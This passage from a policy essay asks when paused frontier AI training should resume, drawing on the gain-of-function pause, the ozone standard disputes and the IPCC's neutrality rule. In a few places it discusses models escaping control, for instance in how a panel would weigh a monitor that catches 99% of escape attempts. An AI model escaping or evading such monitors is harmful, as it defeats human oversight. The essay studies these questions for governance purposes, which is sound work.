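The model also assumes that a halt stops everyone. Suppose one company waits while a rival that does no safety research finishes an equally dangerous run in a year. The world then faces a 5% risk from the rival, however long the first company waits. Waiting still reduces the risk that the first company would add, but this may be a small part of the total.

Rivals affect the best date more directly if resuming would make them less dangerous, for example because the careful company would build defences or set a standard that others copied. Suppose each year of waiting adds half a percentage point to the chance that a careless rival causes the catastrophe. With *L* at 1,000, that adds an expected loss of 5 a year, which doubles *c* from 5 to 10 and shortens the best wait from 3.2 years to 1.8. If the rival would be just as dangerous either way, *c* stays at 5.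 A company that cites its rivals as a reason to resume therefore has to show that its own training would reduce the danger from them.

An international halt could run into a similar problem later. Carlsmith points out that algorithmic research is harder to monitor than large collections of chips. As algorithms improve, someone who evades the halt can do more with the same hidden chips, so the halt may offer less protection over time. The steady decline in risk assumed in the model could then slow or reverse.

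### Slow down or stop

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI Futures Project both want frontier AI to advance more slowly, but they disagree about whether it should stop. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

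The next day, Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project and argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland thought a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The two countries should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

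Part of the disagreement is a factual one about how fast safety research reduces risk. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. In the terms of the model, *k* was then close to zero. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight, and expects that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI speeding up the research. These claims conflict only partly, since a risk can fall greatly and still not be very small, but they imply different speeds. If a tenfold reduction takes two years, *k* is about 1.2, and if it takes ten years, *k* is about 0.23.

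They also differ over how a pause would affect competition with China. Lifland thinks the US lead is much shorter than the slowdown required, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei also supports talks with China, but as one step among several. His worry about authoritarian states counts most against a pause by democracies alone, and would count much less against one that China verifiably observed. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also believes the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Competition with China is therefore a better argument against a long unilateral pause than against a short one.

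Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to it throughout, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are right, Amodei's initial period would cause a delay much shorter than the year or two he hopes to use for safety research. He would let regulators lengthen the period substantially.

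The disagreement about values is harder to isolate. Lifland aims to prevent the development of AI that threatens human existence until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Amodei gives more weight to what delay would cost the sick and the poor, though his promise to stop shows that these benefits would not always be decisive for him. Lifland's fallback plan shows that he also regards losing to China as a serious harm. A verified global pause would help isolate the disagreement because it would remove most of the worry about authoritarian rivals. If Amodei still opposed the pause, the remaining dispute would be about the speed of safety research and the value of the benefits the pause would delay.

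Who does the weighing also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition.

### The pause in gain-of-function research

The US government once halted a controversial kind of gain-of-function research, paid for a formal assessment of its risks and benefits, and then had to decide whether to restart it. This kind of research makes viruses more harmful or better at spreading, usually to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza studies. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it.

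The researchers imposed the first halt themselves. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that 39 scientists agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for sixty days. They extended the pause to about a year, then ended it themselves after leading members of the group announced that some countries had met the conditions for resuming.

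In 2014 government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, discovered forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild strain of flu with H5N1. None of these incidents involved an engineered virus, but they damaged confidence in laboratory safety. On 17 October the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could exempt research urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new policy. The government therefore tied the restart to completing a process and did not name a level of risk that the research had to meet.

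Experts disagreed widely about the risk of gain-of-function research. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, argued that with his laboratory's precautions a pandemic would start once in 33 billion years.

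The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and separately commissioned an ethical analysis from the bioethicist Michael Selgelid. The government's biosecurity advisory board advised on the design of the assessment and asked Gryphon to consider a loss of public confidence in science among the risks (NSABB, 2016). The nuclear commission had left a comparable harm, the residents' fear, out of its assessment.

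*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the three parts of Gryphon's study, whose final document ran to about a thousand pages. One part quantified the risk of laboratory accidents, another used partly quantitative methods to assess the risk of theft and misuse, and the third examined the benefits. The study compared research on altered viruses with research on natural ones, so it measured the change in risk rather than the total risk.

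Selgelid had predicted that even a good assessment would probably not settle what to do. Nobody could estimate with confidence what terrorists might do with a virus or a published method. Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, had also told the board that there were too few data to quantify the benefits, so officials would have to compare an expected number of deaths with a description of better vaccines and surveillance. Even with complete figures, they would have to choose between values, because people who value scientific knowledge for its own sake and people who value it only for the lives it may save could disagree about whether the research was worthwhile.

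Some of the disputed facts also affected estimates of both the risks and the benefits. Critics questioned the benefits because they doubted that results from ferrets would apply to people. Two defenders of the research, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, replied that if ferrets were a poor guide to humans, the altered viruses might also be less dangerous to humans.

Selgelid proposed eight considerations for judging how acceptable research is, with no sharp line between permitted and forbidden work. One was justice, since the risks might fall on people unlikely to benefit. Another was that policy should reflect the public's values, including its attitude to risk.

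In May 2016 the advisory board recommended special review for any experiment likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Such an experiment would have to satisfy eight principles. For example, natural processes had to be able to produce the same virus, there had to be no safer method that worked as well, and the potential benefits to society had to justify the potential risks. Epstein points out that the board did not require those benefits to be specific or likely. It left whoever reviewed each proposal to weigh the risks against the benefits.

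The White House issued guidance based on this advice in January 2017, but the pause remained in force for each department until it set up its own review. The Department of Health and Human Services did so on 19 December 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) reopened funding the same day. When appointed officials lifted the pause, they promised that reviewers would examine the most dangerous projects one at a time, but they did not declare the research safe.

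Several experts welcomed the review but had doubts about how it would work. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Inglesby wanted more detail on how reviewers would weigh risks against benefits, and would have preferred to see the system working before the pause ended. Lipsitch worried that the rule on safer methods would always let through a proposal to find out whether one particular strain could easily become able to spread between ferrets, because only the dangerous experiment could answer that with certainty.

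Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous part of another and rejected one. Epstein contrasts this with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two members of Gryphon's team, argued that the field still lacked basic research and called for better evidence about laboratory accidents.

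The government has since changed direction. COVID-19 revived interest in the rules, although Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the virus came from a laboratory. An executive order of 5 May 2025 imposed a new funding pause on "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, the order gave institutions' own biosafety committees a central role in identifying such research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that a further policy, issued in July 2026 and due to take effect in mid-November, would end federal support for such research. The government justified the policy by saying that in some clear cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential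 risks. The American Society for Microbiology replied that stopping the research would leave the country less able to respond to future outbreaks.

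## How advisers and officials draw the line between science and policy

The microbiologists' reply was partly a forecast, and they know more about outbreaks than most officials do. It was also an argument about what the government should pay for, and their training gives them no special authority on that. Advisers and officials often disagree about which questions expertise can answer, and whoever wins that argument tends to make the decision too. Sociologists call this contest boundary work, meaning people's efforts to classify some questions as scientific and others as not, and so settle who may decide them.

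### What scientists gain from a boundary

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists describe the difference between science and other activities when they want something from the public. Philosophers had long looked instead for a feature that separates science from everything else.

One of his cases was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public money and teaching posts for scientists. The church had more prestige than science and could keep it out of the curriculum, so Tyndall stressed that science was useful and tested its claims against facts. He encouraged a proposal to have the nation pray for one hospital's patients and compare death rates there before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. Engineers were rivals too, because many Britons believed that inventions such as the steam engine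 owed little to scientific research. Tyndall distinguished science from engineering by describing science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake, like reading Homer.

In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists argued with phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, invited the public to check his claims. His opponents replied that only trained people could judge the claims. Combe failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenology section.

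Gieryn's last case was a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication because it feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from it. The panel answered that university research was basic science, which had contributed very little to the leak of information to the Soviets, and that the government should not restrict it. In the same report, the panel argued that America's technological lead, including its military lead, depended on that research.

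Gieryn identified three purposes in these cases. Tyndall wanted to expand scientists' authority into areas that others claimed. The anatomists wanted to exclude rivals, and the panel wanted to protect scientists' autonomy by blaming harmful uses on people outside science. Gieryn did not accuse any of them of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, and they emphasised whichever side helped them.

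An AI company could do all three. It could expand its authority by presenting the acceptable level of risk as an engineering matter, which is roughly what Khlaaf and Myers West accuse developers of doing. It could exclude critics for never having trained a frontier model, and protect its autonomy by treating whatever people do with its models as someone else's responsibility.

### Relabelling a disputed question

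In *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff (1987) applied the idea to government by examining US disputes over chemicals that might cause cancer. When an agency proposes a rule, its opponents pick the evidence apart, and the agency then has to rebuild a plausible scientific case. Jasanoff found that the parties use the language of boundaries to claim the right to interpret the science. She concentrated on three groups of terms: "trans-science" and "science policy", "risk assessment" and "risk management", and "peer review".

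What people call the choice of a curve for estimating the effects of low doses can affect who gets to make it, even though the data are the same. If they call it trans-science, Weinberg's term, they admit that experiments cannot settle it, but scientists still get to say where science stops. Calling it "science policy" suggests that the choice belongs to the agency. If it counts as risk assessment, a company that distrusts the agency can ask for a separate body of scientists to make it, as the chemical industry did before the 1983 Red Book. A demand for peer review also moves the choice towards scientists, and then it matters a good deal who picks the reviewers.

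In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff studied the committees that advise the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration. She found that advice had the most influence when advisers and officials agreed, often over several drafts, which questions the committee would answer and where its job ended. They could then describe the result as science, and outsiders mostly accepted that description. Attempts to separate science from policy strictly and in advance tended to cause more disputes about the boundary. Her findings fitted neither the common view that regulation would improve if scientists had more control over it nor the equally familiar view that it would improve if the public did.

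Jasanoff thought advisory committees should aim for "serviceable truth", meaning knowledge sound enough to support a reasoned decision without making people at risk wait for impossible certainty. *Boundary Organizations*, by Lemos and Kirchhoff, cites her book when describing a wider shift from total separation of science and policy towards a blurred boundary between them. That boundary still has to keep politics from distorting the science and scientists from dominating the policy.

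Her finding explains how advice comes to be accepted, but accepted advice can still be wrong. A committee and an agency can negotiate a boundary between science and policy that suits them both but neglects people who took no part in the negotiation. That risk seems larger in AI, where the company that wants to resume training also controls most of the evidence.

### The science charade

*The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, by the law professor Wendy Wagner (1995), argues that agencies exaggerate how much science contributed to their standards to avoid answering for the policy choices. Outsiders rarely notice because the policy choices are scattered among the scientific steps. In one model of the risk from perchloroethylene, experts tried two values for each of three assumptions that no experiment could settle. The highest resulting estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, so each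 assumption changed the answer about 33-fold on average.

Wagner distinguished agencies that present policy choices as science without noticing, agencies that disguise a compromise after the scientists have started work, and agencies that choose the outcome first and find the science afterwards. Her examples of the last kind include EPA's handling of formaldehyde. EPA declined to regulate it in 1982, then reversed its position within about two years on the same scientific information. The main change was a new administrator, appointed to restore the agency's reputation.

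Her best-documented example is the 1979 standard for ozone, an air pollutant that irritates the lungs. EPA's scientists could not agree on a number, and the defensible values ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. White House staff worried about the economy, while an assistant administrator wanted to keep the existing limit of 0.08. Douglas Costle, who ran EPA, settled on 0.12. He later said that any number would have been "a political loser" and that his choice "was a value judgment".

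In its official explanation, by contrast, EPA gave fifteen pages of scientific justification before acknowledging that no set of facts could determine an undisputed number. It attributed the choice to the administrator's "informed scientific judgment" and covered the economic effects in four sentences. A federal appeals court upheld the standard.

Wagner thought an agency would be irrational not to present its policy choices as science. The public wants both almost complete safety from toxic chemicals and healthy industries, so an official who admits to trading one for the other will anger somebody. Agencies must also invite and answer public comments, which can take a lot of work. EPA once had to address 400 separate issues about a single rule. Technical language reduces the number of people able to object. Interest groups could expose the policy choices, but they usually find it more effective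 to attack the agency's science.

Courts also give agencies a reason to present policy choices as science. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration admitted that nobody could quantify the cancer risk from low levels of benzene. The Supreme Court struck down its benzene standard in 1980 because the agency had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. Yet judges defer heavily to agencies on questions at the frontiers of science, so a decision is more likely to survive a legal challenge if the agency calls it a difficult scientific judgment than if it admits to having made a choice.

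Wagner believed that the charade affected virtually every toxics rule since the late 1970s. Her evidence for this is weaker than her evidence for the 1979 case, which she considered unusually well documented. But her thesis had some support from the other side of these disputes. In *The Reverse Science Charade*, Conrad (2003), a lawyer for the chemical industry, called it "fundamentally correct in many cases".

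### The ozone standard of 2008

In the next big fight over ozone, the scientific advisers and the EPA administrator disagreed in public. According to Legal Planet's *The Bush Ozone Standards and the D.C. Circuit* (2013), the law calls for a standard that is "requisite to protect the public health" in the administrator's judgment, "allowing an adequate margin of safety". The standard was then 0.08 parts per million.

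In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets a national air quality standard. The Clean Air Act calls for standards "requisite" to protect public health, which means neither more nor less strict than necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer added in a separate opinion that the law did not require EPA to eliminate every risk, and that the agency could consider which risks people find acceptable. An administrator therefore has to decide how much risk to leave, but may not justify that choice by the cost of reducing it further. If cost did influence the choice, the administrator would have to defend the standard on other grounds, such as doubts about the health evidence or a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

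Congress had created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) to advise on these standards. Its ozone panel spent nearly two years reviewing EPA's drafts in public meetings, and CASAC then unanimously recommended a level between 60 and 70 parts per billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* describes the panel as drawing "a firm line" because the panel also said there was "no scientific justification" for keeping the old level.

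In March 2008, EPA's administrator, Stephen Johnson, set the ozone limit at 75 parts per billion. The toxicologist Rogene Henderson, who chaired EPA's scientific advisory panel, explained the panel's objection to Congress that May. In *Written Testimony Presented to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, Henderson (2008) said that the panel was pleased to see a lower limit but did not endorse 75 as sufficiently protective. The evidence at such low concentrations was too uncertain to support a single number, so the panel could only give a range. Choosing within the range was a policy decision for the administrator. He could go outside it, but she thought he needed a strong reason.

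Roger McClellan, another toxicologist, testified at the same hearing. He had chaired CASAC two decades earlier and had led a research institute for the chemical industry. In *Statement of Roger O. McClellan* (2008), he argued that the panel moved into policy as soon as it named 70 as the upper limit. He thought research could show the effects of ozone but could not settle "how low is low enough". He also thought Johnson could lawfully have left the level at 80.

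EPA took a similar position in its final rule, which McClellan quoted. It said Johnson had reached a "different policy judgment" from the panel because he gave different weight to a small set of experiments on volunteers who exercised while breathing ozone and to EPA's own estimates of exposure and risk.

| Who | What they treated as science | What they treated as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson, for the panel | Which levels protect health with an adequate margin of safety (60 to 70) | Which level to choose within that range |
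| McClellan | What ozone does at each level, and how uncertain the findings are | Every number, including the upper limit |
| Johnson | The results of the experiments and risk estimates | How much weight to give them, and so the final level (75) |

Henderson's version of the boundary gave the panel control over the upper limit, while Johnson's gave that control to Johnson himself. McClellan seems to have the stronger argument about the upper limit, because calling a margin "adequate" requires deciding how much risk to leave. But Johnson's version also has a weakness. The strength of the evidence from an experiment on volunteers is largely a scientific question, and scientists have a harder time challenging an administrator's answer when he calls it a policy judgment.

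In a second dispute that month, it was policy-makers who were accused of straying into science. EPA must also set a standard to protect vegetation and other aspects of public welfare. Plants respond to ozone that builds up over a growing season, so the panel and EPA wanted to base this standard on the seasonal total. About a week before the deadline, the White House budget office objected, and President George W. Bush decided to keep a single standard for people and plants. Henderson complained that policy-makers had "wandered into scientific issues and they did not do it well". Whether plants respond to the seasonal total is a scientific question, but whether they deserve their own standard is not, even though the law required the government to consider them.

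The dispute reached the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the ozone limit of 75 parts per billion for protecting human health in *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). The judges rejected arguments that the limit was too strict and that it was too lax (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Ozone NAAQS Litigation Group et al. v. EPA*, 2013). Lazarus (2013), an environmental law professor, explained that the line between science and policy decided the case. The advisory panel had not shown that its recommendation rested on science alone, and the court wrote that where the evidence does not point to one outcome, "it is to EPA's judgment that we must defer".

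The judges were stricter about the standard for vegetation, which they sent back to EPA. Oren (2013) concluded in *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* that an agency may disagree with its advisers but has to give a rational explanation. If the panel had reported what it expected to happen to people with asthma at 70 and at 75, and how sure it was, Johnson would have had to dispute those findings or say openly that he accepted the harm.

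The number later changed with the politics. Under President Barack Obama, EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* proposed to replace 75 with a level between 60 and 70. The administration dropped that plan in September 2011, and EPA adopted 70 in 2015. Lazarus saw nothing in the 2013 ruling to suggest the judges would have rejected 70 either.

### The case that the line is real

People who draw the boundary for selfish reasons can still draw it in the right place. The Edinburgh anatomists had their reputations to protect, but phrenology was still wrong. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls sexual appetite and is larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite. According to Gieryn, Combe then defended phrenology as an "estimative" science rather than an exact one.

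The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans made a more general version of this argument in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They thought their colleagues had become good at showing how people construct scientific authority, so good that those colleagues could no longer explain why anyone should consult an expert. They answered that expertise is real and comes from experience, with or without a degree. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work competently with those who do it but not to do it.

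Collins and Evans take an example from the sociologist Brian Wynne. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Its scientists expected the contamination to drop within weeks. They were badly wrong, partly because they relied on what they knew about caesium in clay soils, and the soil on the hills was acidic and peaty. The farmers knew how sheep graze on those hills and could have improved the scientists' experiments, but the scientists largely ignored them. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers' knowledge entitled them to join the technical discussion, and that citizens without such knowledge had no claim to join it but had as much right as anyone to a say in what the government should do.

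The hospital manager in the imaginary restart can make both kinds of claim. She probably knows better than the AI company how long a ward can manage without its computers, and that knowledge is evidence about how much harm an escape could do. Her view that a one in 500 risk is too high is a political claim, and it would deserve the same hearing even if she knew nothing about computers.

Jasanoff and Wynne both replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans had assumed everyone agrees on the question. Somebody has to frame an issue before anyone can identify the relevant experts. If a restart panel asks only whether a model could escape, an economist who studies unemployment has nothing to contribute. This objection is right about the choice of question, but once the panel has chosen one, some people are much better at answering it than others.

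The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. offered advisers more practical guidance in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He described four roles:

- A **pure scientist** publishes findings and takes no interest in the decision.
- A **science arbiter** answers factual questions that the decision-maker asks, such as whether a model reached the internet in any of 400 trials.
- An **issue advocate** argues for one course of action, such as keeping the halt.
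- An **honest broker of policy alternatives** sets out a range of options and what each would involve, and leaves the choice to the decision-maker.

An advocate tries to narrow the decision-maker's options, whereas an honest broker tries to expand or clarify them. Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to advisers who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science, which he called stealth issue advocacy. McClellan in effect accused the ozone panel of this. An honest broker might have listed the expected effects at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 parts per billion without recommending one of those levels.

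Pielke thought the first two roles work well when people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain. If a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive and only needs to know where it is heading. When values conflict and uncertainty is high, as they would before most restarts, advisers have to choose between advocacy and brokering. He thought a varied committee could usually broker better than one person, because one person will rarely do justice to options they dislike. Even a good committee cannot list every option, so the options it picks will still affect the result.

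### Three phrases for a restart panel

A panel that reviews an AI restart could easily hide a value judgment in an ordinary technical phrase, perhaps without meaning to.

**"No credible risk"** can mean that a danger is impossible, that it is too unlikely to matter, or that nobody has produced good evidence of it. The second meaning requires a probability cut-off, and the third puts the burden of proof on the critics. In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission told reactor builders that their environmental reports need not discuss the most severe class of accident, because such accidents were so improbable. Its successor abandoned that policy in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. If an AI panel ignored any danger with less than a one in 10,000 chance per training run, a danger just below the cut-off would have almost a 1% chance of happening at least once over a hundred runs.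 People who would accept one such run might refuse the whole series.

The phrase "adequate safeguards" doesn't specify what the safeguards must be adequate for. A panel can measure whether a monitor catches 99% of escape attempts in a set of tests. Whether that is enough depends on how many attempts to expect, how much harm an escape would do and what a better monitor would cost. If catching 99.9% would double the computation spent on monitoring, a panel that calls the cheaper monitor adequate has weighed the company's money against other people's safety. The ozone law also uses the word "adequate", but it at least names the official who must interpret the word and forbids that official to consider cost.

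A "critical capability" is only partly a property of the model. Testers can find out whether a model breaks into a particular system, but someone first decided that hacking belongs on the list of critical capabilities and that, say, replacing half of a country's office workers does not. The phrase also leaves unclear how much proof is needed. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On that evidence, a restart rule limited to models that have demonstrated such a capability would not have covered Astra, while a rule for any model in which testers cannot exclude the capability would have.

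These phrases become much more factual if someone with the authority to decide defines them beforehand. A legislature could specify which systems a model must fail to break into, with what tools and after how many hours of trying, and the panel would then report a test result. Without a definition, the panel can still replace the phrase with its findings and say what it could not find out. Its members can also say whether they would resume training, if they label that as their own preference. McClellan wanted the ozone panel to acknowledge that its upper limit was likewise a preference.

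## The IPCC rule of being policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

Scientists who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) work under a rule meant to keep such preferences out of their reports. Two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the panel in 1988 to tell governments what researchers know about climate change. Its members are governments, but volunteer experts write its reports. They assess published research, including how strong the evidence is and where researchers disagree, and do no new research for the panel. One working group covers the physical science, another covers the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and the third covers mitigation, or ways to limit warming.

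The IPCC (2010) describes its goal as providing "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive information". A policy-prescriptive report tells decision-makers what they should do, in addition to what would follow from each option. Under the IPCC's governing principles (2013), reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. An author may therefore write that a carbon tax would cut a country's emissions by a tenth, but not that the country ought to adopt the tax.

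The IPCC began without this rule. Its first task included "recommendations", according to the terms of reference for the *Independent Review of the IPCC Assessment Process*. During the panel's first two years, its third working group debated policy options. Mahony recounts in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that several developing countries became uneasy because richer countries supplied most of the participants and might design the world's climate policy. In 1990 the UN set up a separate committee to negotiate a treaty, and the panel increasingly described itself as a scientific body.

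The rule benefited both governments and scientists. Governments could endorse a finding without promising to act on it, and they kept the bargaining over emissions in a forum where each could refuse a deal. Scientists gained a defence against the charge that they were campaigning. *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025) interviewed nine IPCC contributors, who tended to agree that the rule had made their work more legitimate. A similar rule might help with an AI halt, since the United States and China could accept the same account of how a model behaved even if they disagreed about whether anyone should train its successor.

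### Approving a summary line by line

Full IPCC reports can run to thousands of pages, so most of the political argument is about a short summary for policymakers. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments "accept" the long chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line, but "approve" the summary only after discussing and agreeing on every line.

The political scientist Kari De Pryck describes how this works in *Part IV* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022). Governments first approve the report's outline, which lets them request some topics and exclude others. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed even the term "fossil fuel" at this stage. The authors then write on their own and respond to comments from experts and governments. Finally, delegates meet the leading authors for about a week to propose changes to the draft, and the authors respond from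 a podium. If countries cannot agree, the chair may send them to a separate meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, or to a huddle at the back of the room. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

Delegates can ask for clearer wording, more caveats or a different emphasis, and they can agree to delete a passage, but they cannot make the summary contradict the chapters. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2011), approval means that the summary is consistent with the facts in the full report, and the leading authors advise on whether it is. De Pryck observes that overriding the authors would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors can also threaten to resign, as some did when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 report. The philosopher John Broome recalled that the threat made the delegates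 "suddenly more cooperative".

Many of the arguments concern single words. In 2021 Saudi Arabia objected to calling human influence on the climate "unequivocal". The anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly describes in the same collection how delegates agreed to replace "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land" in the statement about warming. The authors accepted the change because the evidence was unequivocal for all three, and the word "unequivocal" stayed in the revised sentence.

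Delegates also argue about the IPCC's standard terms for uncertainty. Authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how much experts agree. When they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A restart panel could use both scales, for example by estimating a 1-in-500 chance of escape with low confidence. An official would know that the number rests on thin evidence.

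The authors can refuse changes to the summary, but this protects it much better against false additions than against deletions. They can show that a new sentence has no basis in the chapters. But any summary has to leave things out, so deleting a true sentence rarely makes the summary contradict the chapters.

### Who decides what is "dangerous"

The climate convention of 1992 aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Governments agreed on the word "dangerous" without saying how much warming it meant. Its meaning, like that of "safe to resume", depends on how much harm is acceptable, though both terms sound like measurements.

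The IPCC's synthesis report, *Climate Change 2001* (Watson, Albritton et al., 2001), states that science can provide essential evidence for deciding what is dangerous, but that such decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". According to the report, the answer would vary between regions, and attitudes to risk would vary between countries and generations. Governments approved this text paragraph by paragraph, so they agreed in writing that the choice was not one for scientists alone.

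The authors then organised the evidence around five "reasons for concern": damage to unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage, and large-scale events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. A diagram known as the "burning embers" gave each reason a column that changed from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose. Someone who cares most about coral reefs will find red at a smaller rise in temperature than someone who cares most about total damage. The diagram does not rank the columns, so readers make their own value judgment about which matters most, though the authors had to judge where the colours changed.

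Government reviewers disagreed about whether the diagram was neutral. Mahony reports that one American reviewer thought it came too close to prescribing policy just by implying there was enough evidence to judge what was dangerous. Other reviewers thought it showed dangerous effects starting at too high a temperature. An American reviewer of the updated chapter for the next assessment found it almost "theological", while a German one wanted it to engage more with a proposed limit of 2°C. In 2014 Britain, supported by Slovenia, asked for dotted lines to be removed from a new version to make it look scientifically neutral.

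Governments chose the limits on warming. In the years after the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, they agreed to keep warming below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, which the public came to see as a safe limit that scientists had identified. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues replied in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment had clearly justified 2°C as safe, and that science alone could not. NRDC's *An Argument of Degree* quotes a history of the target which found that policy-makers had treated it as a scientific result and scientists had treated it as a political issue, so each group could think the other was responsible for the number. The same could easily happen with a threshold for AI training if a company credits it to outside experts and the experts think they are only applying the company's policy.

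Governments later ordered a review of the 2°C goal. More than seventy experts discussed the goal with governments, according to a notice from the UN climate convention's secretariat, *Report of Experts Dialogue on 2013-2015 Review Released* (UNFCCC, 2015). EcoEquity's *The 2C warming limit* (2015) quotes the resulting report, which recommended treating the goal as a "defence line" and not as a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe. According to a summary by the IISD, a Canadian research institute, the science on a 1.5°C limit was less robust, but the report still favoured pushing the defence line as low as possible. This recommendation went further than the IPCC's rule would allow. In December 2015, after hearing from the experts, governments adopted a stricter goal in the Paris Agreement, promising to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

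### The graph that governments removed

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on mitigation. The draft included a graph showing emissions by country income group. The 1992 climate convention had placed stronger obligations on a fixed list of developed countries. By 2014, much of the growth in emissions came from middle-income countries such as China, and negotiators were arguing about how to divide obligations under the future Paris Agreement. The graph might have strengthened the case for asking more of middle-income countries. Several governments objected, and the graph did not appear in the approved summary, although it remained in the longer technical summary.

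Delegates also fought over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for developed countries, had worked. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that about three-quarters of the draft summary's text on that subject was cut. De Pryck reports that frustrated authors suggested the summary had become one by policymakers instead of for them.

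The objectors had a point, because emissions data don't determine how countries should be grouped. An author could group them by income, region or treaty status, and could count emissions per person, per year or since 1850. Each choice helps some countries in negotiations. But the summary could have shown emissions under several groupings. By removing the graph, governments withheld relevant facts from readers in the name of neutrality. An international AI panel could face a similar demand to remove a graph if it compared how often models escaped from different companies. A government whose leading developer had the worst record would have a reason to call the comparison prescriptive.

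### Pathways that relied on carbon removal

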